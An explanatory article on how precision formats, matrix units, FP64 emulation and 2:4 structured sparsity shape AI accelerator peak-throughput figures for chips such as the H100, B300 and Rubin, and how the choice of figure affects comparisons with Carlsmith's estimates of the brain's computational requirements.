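# Precision and sparsity conventions in accelerator peak-throughput figures, and what they do to comparisons with the brain

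## What peak-throughput figures and brain estimates count

An AI accelerator is a chip that does very large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Its speed is usually measured by peak throughput, which is the number of operations per second the chip would complete if every arithmetic unit worked on every tick of its clock. People often compare computers with the human brain by dividing this figure by an estimate of the operations per second that would be enough to do what a brain does. Choosing the peak figure is harder than doing the division, because a modern accelerator has many peak figures and they differ widely.

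NVIDIA lists speeds for its H100 data-centre chip ranging from 34 to 3,958 TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), a 116-fold difference. The lowest figure is for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers (FP64) and is dense, which means that it includes only operations the chip performs. The highest is for 8-bit numbers (FP8) and is sparse, which means that it also includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

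Suppose that 10^15 operations per second, or 1,000 TFLOPS, would be enough to match a brain. That is about thirty H100s at the dense FP64 figure, but just over a quarter of one H100 at the sparse FP8 figure. Which figure to use depends on what the brain estimate counts, and the people who make such estimates did not start from a chip maker's specification table.

### Operations, formats and matrix units

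A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of floating-point numbers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and vendors write trillions of them per second as TFLOPS. For whole-number formats such as INT8, vendors drop "floating-point" from the name and write TOPS, but they count operations the same way.

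A number format defines how a computer represents a number in bits. FP64 uses 64 bits for each number, FP16 uses 16 and FP8 uses 8. A format with fewer bits has lower precision, meaning that it can distinguish fewer neighbouring values, but the circuits that multiply its numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip.

Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. Chip makers usually call the hardware version a fused multiply-add and count it as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. For example, in its description of the A100, the H100's predecessor, NVIDIA (2020) equates 64 FP64 fused multiply-adds per clock cycle with 128 operations. Counting each fused multiply-add as one operation would halve every peak figure without changing the speed of the chips.

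Accelerators have two kinds of circuit for this step. Vector units work through long lists of numbers and can do many sorts of calculation. Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, do little except multiply small blocks of numbers together, but they do it much faster, and it is mostly what neural networks need. The peak can differ between the two circuits even when the number format is the same. The H100's vector units peak at 34 TFLOPS in dense FP64, and NVIDIA gives 67 TFLOPS for the matrix units in the same format.

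### How a peak comes out of a multiplication

Nobody has to run a program to obtain a peak. It is a product of design facts:

peak = processors × multiply-accumulates per processor per clock cycle × 2 × clock cycles per second

NVIDIA publishes every number needed to calculate the A100's peak throughput. The chip has 108 processors, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors. Each contains four matrix units, and each matrix unit can do 256 multiply-accumulates per cycle on 16-bit inputs, so one processor does 1,024. The whole chip therefore does 110,592 multiply-accumulates per cycle, or 221,184 operations if the multiply and the add are counted separately. Multiplying by the clock rate of 1,410 MHz, or 1.41 billion cycles per second, gives 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, which is the 312 TFLOPS (FP16, dense) that NVIDIA advertises.

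The formula also gives the correct result for two other published figures. Each A100 processor also has 64 vector units for 32-bit numbers, and each unit does one multiply-accumulate per cycle. Replacing 1,024 with 64 in the formula gives 19.5 TFLOPS (FP32, dense). The older V100 has 80 processors, each doing 512 multiply-accumulates per cycle at a clock of 1.53 GHz, and the formula gives 125 TFLOPS (FP16, dense).

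Some of these terms need qualification. The full A100 design has 128 processors, but the product ships with 108. The clock speed is the boost clock, the highest rate in the specification. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* pointed out that the chip may not hold that rate under heavy work. Because the formula multiplies by clock speed, a chip running 10% slower has a ceiling 10% lower. The formula also has no term for memory, and assumes that the right numbers are waiting at the inputs of every unit on every cycle. A peak is therefore a ceiling on what the chip can do in one format on one kind of circuit, and how close a real program comes to it has to be measured.

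### Counting spikes through synapses

The brain has no specification table, so estimators have to derive its figures from biology. The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical impulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the points where the neuron connects to others. At each synapse, the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and neuroscientists often summarise the size of that change in a single number, the synaptic weight. When the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

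The commonest way to turn this into a computing requirement is to choose one event, the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and assign it a cost:

FLOP/s = synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike through synapse

The most thorough treatment is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. It collects earlier estimates of this kind going back to the 1980s. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 synapse operations per second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom used about half as many synapses, but 100 impulses per second and 5 bits per signal, and got 10^17. The estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^17, not always in FLOP. Carlsmith found that most of the spread came from different synapse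 counts and firing rates, and little from different methods. The estimates' rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might appear, because a flaw in the method would affect all of them.

Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, well below most earlier estimates, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings from living brains may also overstate the rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the quiet ones. Multiplying the synapse count by the firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

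The last factor is the least certain. Carlsmith's low estimate is one FLOP per spike through synapse, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high estimate is 100 FLOP. Of these, 40 come from an estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar, who works on analogue and biological computation, and cover the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds. The rest allow for complications that nobody yet understands well. These values give a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

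Two more processes could in principle raise the estimate. The first is the neuron combining its inputs and either firing or not. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives a spike perhaps once a second or less, so the two effects roughly cancel. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, where the upper figure covers the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic model of the currents through a neuron's membrane, at steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Over 10^11 neurons this again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The second process is learning, meaning the changes in synapses with experience, for which Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. Strictly, one should add the three ranges and report 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith declined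 to because the ranges were too arbitrary to justify the extra digit.

### How much weight the range can bear

Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match the human brain at the tasks it performs. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. All three estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

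There are credible arguments for a higher estimate. The method counts no FLOPs for a synapse when no spike arrives. Many brain simulations do compute at those moments, and one FLOP per synapse per millisecond already comes to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. A group led by David Beniaguev trained an artificial neural network to reproduce a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and the network used around 10^10 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this result some weight, but not a lot, because the network had to predict individual spikes and voltages very precisely and a smaller one might be enough.

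On the other side, Carlsmith tested component counting on a V100, whose peak throughput is known. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock of roughly 10^9 cycles per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real peak is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000, purely because it counts at the wrong level. Neurons and synapses may be the wrong level too, since they are noisy and large groups of them often seem to carry only a handful of variables. In a shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) finds the case that smaller budgets would suffice more compelling than the case that larger ones are necessary, while noting that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

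The 10^21 figure comes from Landauer's principle in physics, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If one FLOP is enough to do the useful work the brain does with each erasure, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain. Carlsmith does not regard this as a clean physical bound, because the brain need not compute in steps that resemble FLOPs. Carlsmith is persuaded more by how far the brain is from any such limit. A single spike in the cortex dissipates over ten billion times the minimum for erasing a bit.

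Carlsmith also gives probabilities for a narrower question, the FLOP/s needed by a model with a working counterpart for every neuron and synapse: about 15% for less than 10^13, 30% for 10^13 to 10^15, 30% for 10^15 to 10^17, and 20% for 10^17 to 10^21. The median is near 10^15, which is probably why people quote that number as though it were a measurement. But these probabilities imply a better than one in five chance that the true figure is at least a hundred times larger than 10^15.

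### Enough, but not equivalent

Carlsmith explicitly rejects the common reading of 10^15 as the speed of the brain, in the way that 312 TFLOPS (FP16, dense) is the speed of an A100. His analogy is to someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river, where the only existing bridge is made of steel. By studying the steel bridge and working out how many bricks would do the work of its steel, they could conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but they would not know the smallest number that would be enough. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no answer until the person asking it says what they want to know.

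The brain estimate is also a compute budget. Leaving aside the dense FP64 and sparse FP8 figures for now, dividing a chip's peak throughput by the estimate can show at most that the chip supplies some multiple of a budget that Carlsmith judges more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks. It cannot show that the chip is equivalent to that many brains, because the estimate would still be correct if a much more efficient algorithm could do the same tasks with 10^12 FLOP/s.

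Carlsmith's estimate also assumes enough memory and communication to keep every operation supplied, and he warns that the FLOP/s figures therefore don't show which actual computers could do what a brain does. A chip's peak figure rests on the same assumption, so both numbers leave out the same requirements, which are large. At one byte per synapse, the brain's weights would fill 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take between 1,250 and 12,500 of them, even on the count that gives one chip four times the brain's FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes his brain simulation needed for its synaptic weights, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

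Moving the weights is as much of a problem as storing them. The A100's main memory delivers 1,555 gigabytes per second, or about 780 billion 16-bit numbers per second. To reach 312 TFLOPS (FP16, dense), the chip has to use each number it fetches in about 400 operations. In the one-FLOP model of a synapse, a spike requires only one addition, and the same weight may not be needed again for one to ten seconds. An A100 that ran this model by fetching each weight as its spike arrived would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

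## How the number format sets a chip's peak

In the formula for a chip's peak, only the number of multiply-accumulates each processor can do per cycle changes with the number format. The number of processors and the clock rate stay the same. The multiply-accumulates per cycle depend on how many bits each number has, which circuit multiplies the numbers and how much silicon the designers gave to the format. On NVIDIA's B300, a chip from 2025, the dense peak in FP4 is more than 10,000 times the dense peak in FP64.

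### What the bits are for

A floating-point format divides its bits among a sign, an exponent and a significand, which holds the digits:

value = ± significand × 2^exponent

In binary, 6.5 is 1.101 × 2^2, with significand 1.101 and exponent 2. The first digit of a binary significand is almost always 1, so the format does not store it, and 23 stored bits give 24 significant bits. Extra exponent bits widen the range of sizes a format can represent, and extra significand bits raise its precision.

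| Format | Sign + exponent + stored significand bits | Significant bits | Largest value | One third rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 + 11 + 52 | 53 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 0.3333333333333333 |
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | 24 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.33333334 |
| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 | 11 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.33325 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | 8 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.33398 |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | 11 | 65,504 | 0.33325 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 + 4 + 3 | 4 | 448 | 0.34375 |
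| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 + 5 + 2 | 3 | 57,344 | 0.3125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 + 2 + 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |

FP8 comes in two layouts, E4M3 and E5M2, whose names give the number of exponent (E) and significand, or "mantissa" (M), bits. INT8 has no exponent, so its 256 values, the whole numbers from −128 to 127, are equally spaced.

FP4 has only fifteen distinct values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. To cover a useful range, the hardware lets a small block of numbers share a scale factor. In NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, each block has 16 numbers and an 8-bit scale, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). The scale raises the average storage per number from 4 bits to 4.5.

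TF32 is the format most likely to mislead. Despite its name, it has only 19 bits, with the exponent width of FP32 and the significand width of FP16. Programs still store ordinary 32-bit numbers, and the matrix unit ignores the last 13 bits of each. Because the software doesn't have to change, NVIDIA advertises TF32 on the H100 as one petaflop (1,000 TFLOPS) for "single-precision matrix-multiply operations", although single precision traditionally means FP32. The petaflop figure also assumes sparsity. The H100's dense peak is 495 TFLOPS in TF32 and 67 TFLOPS in real FP32.

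### Why shorter numbers are faster

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit adds the exponents and multiplies the significands. The addition takes little circuitry, but the multiplication works like long multiplication, with every digit of one number multiplied by every digit of the other, so two n-bit significands need n² one-bit products. That is 2,809 for FP64, 576 for FP32, 121 for FP16, 64 for BF16, 16 for FP8 in its E4M3 layout and 4 for FP4. A multiplier's area is roughly proportional to this count. If only multiplier area mattered, a designer could replace each FP32 multiplier with 36 FP8 multipliers.

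Real chips gain much less than that. On the H100's matrix units, each halving of the number's length doubles the dense peak, from 495 TFLOPS in TF32 to 989 in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8. We would expect a doubling if the limit were the wiring that carries numbers to the multipliers, since a path 1,024 bits wide can deliver 32 numbers of 32 bits per cycle, 64 of 16 bits or 128 of 8 bits.

Two comparisons within the H100's figures support this. TF32 and FP16 both have 11 significant bits and so need the same size of multiplier, yet FP16 is twice as fast. A TF32 number still takes up 32 bits on its way to the multiplier. FP16 and BF16 have the same peak, although a BF16 multiplier needs only about half as many one-bit products. The circuitry for the running sum also does not shrink much with shorter inputs, because matrix units usually keep the sum in a longer format than the inputs.

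A shorter storage format doesn't always raise the peak. NVIDIA's Rubin, the 2026 successor to the B300, can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values. As Ibarra and colleagues explain, the matrix unit looks up the value and then multiplies in FP8. This saves memory and reduces the time spent moving weights, but throughput is still limited to the chip's FP8 peak.

### What the matrix units add

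The H100's dense peak rises about thirtyfold from FP32 to FP8, from 67 to 1,979 TFLOPS. An FP8 number is a quarter as long as an FP32 number, and on this chip the shorter length accounts for only a factor of four, although people often credit the whole gain to lower precision.

Most of the rest comes from a change of circuit. The 67 is a vector-unit figure and the 1,979 a matrix-unit figure. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on these chips, lists FP16 peaks for both circuits, which makes it possible to separate the two gains:

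| Change on the H100 | Dense peak before and after (TFLOPS) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 to FP16, both on vector units | 66.9 → 133.8 | 2× |
| Vector units to matrix units, both in FP16 | 133.8 → 989.4 | 7.4× |
| FP16 to FP8, both on matrix units | 989.4 → 1,978.9 | 2× |

Matrix units are faster because they reuse their inputs. A vector unit needs new inputs for every multiply-accumulate. Multiplying two blocks of 16 by 16 numbers takes 4,096 multiply-accumulates but has only 512 inputs, so each input is used 16 times. The chip can then use less of its area for fetching numbers and reading instructions, and more for arithmetic. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of 47 chips by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also attributes the speed to data compression in hardware and the removal of surplus buffers.

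The gain from matrix units varies with the format and the chip. On the H100 it is a factor of 7.4 in dense FP16 but only 2 in FP64. For the MI355X, a 2025 competitor to the B300, AMD gives dense FP16 peaks of 157 TFLOPS on vector units and 2,500 on matrix units, a factor of 16, but identical peaks for the two in FP32 and FP64. A program whose work does not fit into matrix multiplication is limited to the vector peak in any format. Matching a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s in dense FP16 therefore takes about one H100 at the matrix peak, but seven or eight at the vector peak.

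Averages over many chips combine the two gains. Epoch AI reports on its data page that, compared with FP32 without matrix units, TF32 is on average about 6 times as fast, 16-bit formats on matrix units 11 times and INT8 on matrix units 13 times. Its 2023 study put these at about 5, 8 and 13 times, and 4-bit integers at 18 times. That study excluded chips whose peak was no higher in the shorter formats, so its averages apply only to chips with hardware for those formats.

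The same data page mixes sparse and dense figures. Epoch AI writes there that the H100 is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32, which is the sparse INT8 peak of 3,958 TOPS divided by the dense FP32 peak of 67 TFLOPS. The page's own table lists the dense INT8 peak, 2 × 10^15 operations per second, which gives a ratio of about 30, the same as in the 2023 study.

### The mix is a design choice

A chip's designers decide how to divide its limited area among number formats. The table below gives dense peaks in TFLOPS, or TOPS for INT8, using the faster of the vector and matrix units. "None" means the chip has no native hardware rate for the format, and a dash means no clear figure is available.

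| Chip | FP64 | FP32 | TF32 | BF16/FP16 | INT8 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 67 | 67 | 495 | 989 | 1,979 | 1,979 | none |
| NVIDIA B200 | 37 | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.25 | 75 | 1,125 | 2,250 | 154 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 130 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 157 | none | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,100 |
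| AMD MI455X | 5 | 315 | none | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 |
| Google TPU v5p | – | – | – | 459 | 918 | none | none |
| Google Ironwood | – | – | – | 2,307 | – | 4,614 | none |
| Google TPU 8t | – | – | – | – | – | – | 12,600 |
| Google TPU 8i | – | – | – | – | – | 10,100? | 10,100? |

NVIDIA publishes the B200 and B300 figures for boards of eight chips. For TF32, 16-bit and 8-bit formats it prints only the sparse figure and states in a footnote that the dense figure is half that. A B200's dense BF16 peak is therefore the board's 36 PFLOPS divided by 16 (eight chips, times two for sparsity), or 2,250 TFLOPS. NVIDIA rounds the B300's eight-chip sparse INT8 total to 3 POPS (3,000 TOPS), which is too coarse to be much use, so the 154 TOPS figure comes from Lockwood.

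The B200 and B300 have the same dense peaks in TF32, BF16 and FP8. The B300's FP4 peak is 1.5 times the B200's, but its INT8 peak is lower by a factor of 29 and its FP64 peak by a factor of 30. Epoch AI records the same drop in INT8, from 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on the B200 to 1.6 × 10^14 on Blackwell Ultra, the B300's design name. According to *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), both chips use the same manufacturing process, so NVIDIA made room for the extra FP4 circuits by cutting units for higher-precision formats. INT8 is only about twice as fast as FP32 on the B300, so Epoch's average gain of 13 times does not apply to this chip.

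"8-bit performance" no longer refers to a single number. INT8 and FP8 have the same peak on the H100, but on Rubin FP8 is 70 times as fast as INT8. AMD also favored FP8, though less sharply, in the MI455X, which it launched in July 2026. AMD lists the chip's dense FP8 peak at 20.1 PFLOPS, four times that of the MI355X, and its INT8 peak at an unchanged 5 POPS.

Peak throughput also no longer simply doubles from one format to the next. Rubin's dense FP8 peak is more than four times its BF16 peak. Ibarra and colleagues report that NVIDIA doubled the rate of each matrix unit in FP8 and FP4, partly by doubling the number of products that one instruction adds into each sum. On the B300, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8, although its numbers are half as long. AMD's MI355X runs FP6 at the speed of FP4, but the MI455X, one generation later, runs it at the speed of FP8.

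A number format can disappear from the specifications of later chips. Epoch AI's data include a TF32 peak of 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for AMD's 2024 MI325X, but AMD lists no TF32 rate for either of the later chips.

AMD's plans for 2027 show that a chip's FP64 speed depends on what its designers prioritize. The MI455X reaches 5 TFLOPS in dense FP64. Its sister chip, the MI430X, has the same memory capacity and bandwidth, but AMD designed it for scientific simulation and projects 288 TFLOPS of hardware FP64. The MI430X is slower in FP4, where AMD projects 9.2 PFLOPS without saying whether the figure is dense or sparse. The MI455X reaches 40.3 PFLOPS in FP4, which ServeTheHome confirms is dense.

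The gap between a chip's highest and lowest peak figures therefore varies between chips, which affects comparisons with the brain. On the H100, the fastest dense format is 59 times as fast as vector-unit FP64. On the B300, matching 10^15 operations per second takes 800 chips in dense FP64 but less than a tenth of one chip in dense FP4. A chart of FP64 peaks would place the B300 thirty times further from the brain than the B200, which would be a misleading picture of NVIDIA's progress.

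### Google's missing labels

Google's figures are harder to interpret because the company often gives a speed without a format. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists 42.5 exaflops (42.5 × 10^18 operations per second) for a group of 9,216 Ironwood chips but doesn't name the format. The figure is for FP8. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) gives 42.52 exaflops in FP8 and 21.26 in BF16, or 4,614 and 2,307 TFLOPS per chip. Ironwood was the first of Google's chips with FP8. Below 16 bits, the older TPU v5p had only INT8, and its totals work out to 918 TOPS per chip in INT8 and 459 TFLOPS in BF16.

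Google doesn't label these peaks dense or sparse either. The "SparseCore" circuits on its chips aren't evidence that the peaks are sparse, since Google designed them for recommendation systems and they are unrelated to skipping zeros in a matrix multiplication. The BF16 peak is exactly half the FP8 peak, which is consistent with both being dense, and the table treats them as dense.

The two TPUs of 2026 are a worse case, because sources disagree on the number format of one chip's peak. Tom's Hardware, citing Google, lists the TPU 8t at 12.6 PFLOPS and the TPU 8i at 10.1, both in FP4. But heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives a group of 1,152 TPU 8i chips 11.6 exaflops in FP8, which is also 10.1 PFLOPS per chip. Google Cloud explains that native FP4 doubles the throughput of the TPU 8t's matrix units, which puts that chip's 8-bit peak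 at about 6.3 PFLOPS. The TPU 8i is therefore 60% faster than the TPU 8t on 8-bit work if its figure is FP8, but 20% slower on FP4 work if its figure is FP4. The FP8 reading seems slightly more likely, since heise adds that Google concentrated on FP8 and INT8 in this chip, but the same article compares the two chips' figures directly, as though they shared a format.

### Native and emulated FP64

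Rubin appears to reverse the B300's cut in FP64 throughput, with 33 TFLOPS (dense) compared with 1.25 for the B300 and 37 for the earlier B200. NVIDIA also lists 200 TFLOPS for Rubin under "FP64 DGEMM", where DGEMM is the standard name for multiplying two FP64 matrices. The 33 TFLOPS figure comes from FP64 circuits, while the 200 is emulated, meaning that low-precision matrix units compute pieces that software combines into an FP64 result.

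The method is called the Ozaki scheme. In early 2024, researchers in Japan used it to multiply FP64 matrices with INT8 operations on NVIDIA's matrix units, faster than the same chips could in native FP64, as TechBriefly (2026) recounts. The principle is the one behind multiplying large numbers on paper:

1. Cut each FP64 significand into short slices. Eight slices of 7 bits cover its 53 bits.
2. Collect the first slices of all the numbers into one matrix, the second slices into another, and so on. Each slice is now small enough for INT8.
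3. Multiply the slice matrices of one input by those of the other. INT8 products are whole numbers, so the units can add them up without rounding.
4. Shift each result to its proper place and add the results together.

Eight slices on each side make 64 pairs, but many affect only digits beyond the last one FP64 can hold. Leaving those out reduces the number to 36, so one FP64 matrix multiplication takes 36 INT8 multiplications of the same size. A B200 has a dense INT8 peak of 4,500 TOPS, so the ceiling for this method is 4,500 ÷ 36, or 125 TFLOPS, not counting the time spent slicing the inputs and reassembling the result. That is over three times the chip's native FP64 peak of 37 TFLOPS.

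By the same calculation, Rubin's 250 TOPS of dense INT8 would yield about 7 TFLOPS of emulated FP64, so its 200 TFLOPS must come from emulation on some other format. FP8 is a plausible candidate, because its peak of 17,500 TFLOPS would allow about 87 FP8 operations for each FP64 operation. The arithmetic is easier to follow for FP32, for which NVIDIA lists an emulated peak of 400 TFLOPS. Three BF16 numbers, with 8 significant bits each, can hold the 24 significant bits of one FP32 number, so multiplying two FP32 numbers takes nine BF16 multiplications. Dividing Rubin's dense BF16 peak of 4,000 TFLOPS by nine gives 444 TFLOPS, a little above the listed figure.

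People disagree about whether the result should be called FP64. Dan Ernst of NVIDIA told reporters that "it's still FP64", only constructed differently, and noted that programmers emulated floating-point arithmetic in the 1950s, before any machine had circuits for it. NVIDIA says its software inspects the input matrices, chooses enough slices to match or beat native accuracy, and switches back to the native circuits where emulation offers no benefit. In a weather-forecasting library, emulated FP32 made matrix products 2.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy.

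AMD is more sceptical. Dataconomy reports that the company has reservations about accuracy and that its researcher Nicholas Malaya considers the method good for well-conditioned problems, in which small errors in the input stay small in the output. According to Lockwood's *Ozaki scheme*, AMD also objects that the slices take up a lot of memory, which many scientific programs are already short of.

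NVIDIA is probably right about accuracy, at least for matrix multiplication with the safeguards on. But the safeguards can make the software fall back to native circuits, which lowers the peak from 200 TFLOPS to 33. Bayraktar (2025) explained in a talk on the software that users had to switch emulation on in the first release. Emulation also speeds up only matrix multiplication, so the peak for all other FP64 work stays at 33 TFLOPS. Unlike an ordinary peak, which counts the operations the circuits carry out, the emulated figure counts the FP64 operations that would have given the same answer. The circuits perform many more operations than that to produce it.

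The distinction between native and emulated throughput is easy to lose. In NVIDIA's specifications, a footnote marks the emulated figures for a board of eight Rubins, but the footnote on the same rows for a single Rubin identifies them only as dense. Tom's Hardware listed Rubin's emulated 400 TFLOPS as "Matrix FP32" next to 315 for AMD's MI455X, which makes Rubin look faster. In native FP32, Rubin's peak is 130 TFLOPS and the MI455X's is 315. AMD advertises the MI430X as 8.7 times as fast as Rubin in FP64, based on Rubin's native 33 TFLOPS. Compared with Rubin's emulated 200 TFLOPS, it would be 1.4 times as fast.

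## How structured sparsity raises the figure

Sparse peaks, like NVIDIA's emulated FP64 figures, include operations that the circuits never perform. They rely on 2:4 structured sparsity, which lets a matrix unit skip half of its multiplications if enough of the weights are zero. Counting the skipped multiplications doubles the peak on most chips.

### Skipping half the multiplications

Many weights in a trained neural network are close to zero, and setting them to exactly zero, a step called pruning, often changes the output very little. Turning those zeros into speed is harder. If they fall at random, the chip has to look up where each surviving weight belongs, and a network that has lost 95% of its weights may run no faster than before. NVIDIA therefore chose a regular pattern for the A100, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and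 colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*, describe how to prepare and run such a network:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. In each group of four neighbouring weights, set the two smallest to zero, ignoring their signs.
3. Repeat the training with those zeros held fixed, so that the surviving weights adjust to the loss.
4. Store only the two survivors of each group, each with a 2-bit code for its position. Four 16-bit weights fill 64 bits, while two survivors and their codes fill 36.
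5. When the network runs, the matrix unit uses the codes to select the two matching inputs out of four, and multiplies only those.

Suppose four weights are 0.1, −3, 2 and 0.2, and their inputs are 5, 1, 4 and 7. The products add up to 0.5 − 3 + 8 + 1.4 = 6.9. Pruning sets the weights 0.1 and 0.2 to zero, and the matrix unit then computes only −3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 5. That takes two multiply-accumulates, or 4 operations. An ordinary matrix unit would also multiply the two zeros and get the same answer in 8 operations. The sparse peak counts 8 operations even though the chip performed 4. Retraining has to make up for the error that pruning introduced, which is the difference between 6.9 and 5.

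The H100 has no extra multipliers for sparse work. At its sparse 16-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOPS, it performs 989 trillion operations per second, the same as its dense peak. Matching 10^15 operations per second in FP8 therefore takes about half an H100, whereas the sparse FP8 figure implies a quarter.

### From the footnote to the headline

NVIDIA's H100 table lists eight speeds. Five have an asterisk showing that they assume sparsity, and the table omits their dense equivalents. The other three are dense. A reader who compares FP32 (67 TFLOPS, dense) with TF32 (989 TFLOPS, sparse) would therefore see a gain of about 15 times, when the dense gain is about 7 times.

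The same page advertises the TF32 petaflop "with zero code changes". That is true only of the dense half of the figure, because the other half requires a pruned matrix. The rule for TF32 is even stricter than 2:4, with one zero in every two neighbouring weights, and Mishra and colleagues state that the application must supply the matrix in compressed form. An unchanged program can therefore reach at most 495 TFLOPS (TF32, dense).

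NVIDIA's newer documents are clearer, though they follow a different convention. For the DGX B300, a system of eight chips, NVIDIA prints both figures, sparse first. For Rubin, it lists 50 PFLOPS under "NVFP4 Inference" and 35 under "NVFP4 Training". According to the footnotes, the first figure is sparse and the second is dense, a difference the row names don't mention. The FP8, 16-bit and TF32 figures for Rubin are all dense. The printed 16-bit peaks are 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100 and 4,000 for Rubin, a ratio of about two, but the H100 figure is sparse, and the ratio between the dense peaks is about four.

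News reports on Rubin compared its sparse figure with a dense figure for Blackwell, the design behind the B200. SiliconANGLE (2026) set Rubin's 50 petaflops beside Blackwell's 10, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave the gain as five times. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell if both figures are dense, and 2.5 times if both are sparse.

People who know these conventions well still make mistakes with them. Epoch AI's 59-fold gain for the H100 is one example. In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) complain that NVIDIA's headline figures assume sparsity, but later describe Rubin's 50 PFLOPS as dense. That error raises Rubin's apparent gain over the B300 from 2.3 times to more than three.

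### The ratio is no longer always two

For several years a reader could recover the dense figure by halving the sparse one. That no longer works in FP4. NVIDIA's own documents give these peaks:

| Chip and format | Dense (PFLOPS) | Sparse (PFLOPS) | Sparse ÷ dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, FP16 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 2 |
| Blackwell, FP8 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Blackwell, FP4 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300), FP8 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
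| Blackwell Ultra (B300), FP4 | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35 | 50 | 1.43 |

The Blackwell figures, from NVIDIA's description of the B300's design, are about 11% higher than the per-chip peaks for its eight-chip boards.

With the B300, NVIDIA raised the dense FP4 peak by half, to 15 PFLOPS, but left the sparse peak at 20, so a chart of sparse FP4 figures would show no improvement over the previous chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025) incorrectly listed the sparse peak as 30 PFLOPS, presumably by doubling the dense figure.

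In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported 33.3 PFLOPS dense for Rubin, a sparse-to-dense ratio of 3:2. They reported the same ratio for a planned sister chip, the Rubin CPX. NVIDIA's current specification gives 35 PFLOPS dense for Rubin, which supersedes their figure. Halving Rubin's sparse figure of 50 PFLOPS would give 25, which is almost 30% too low.

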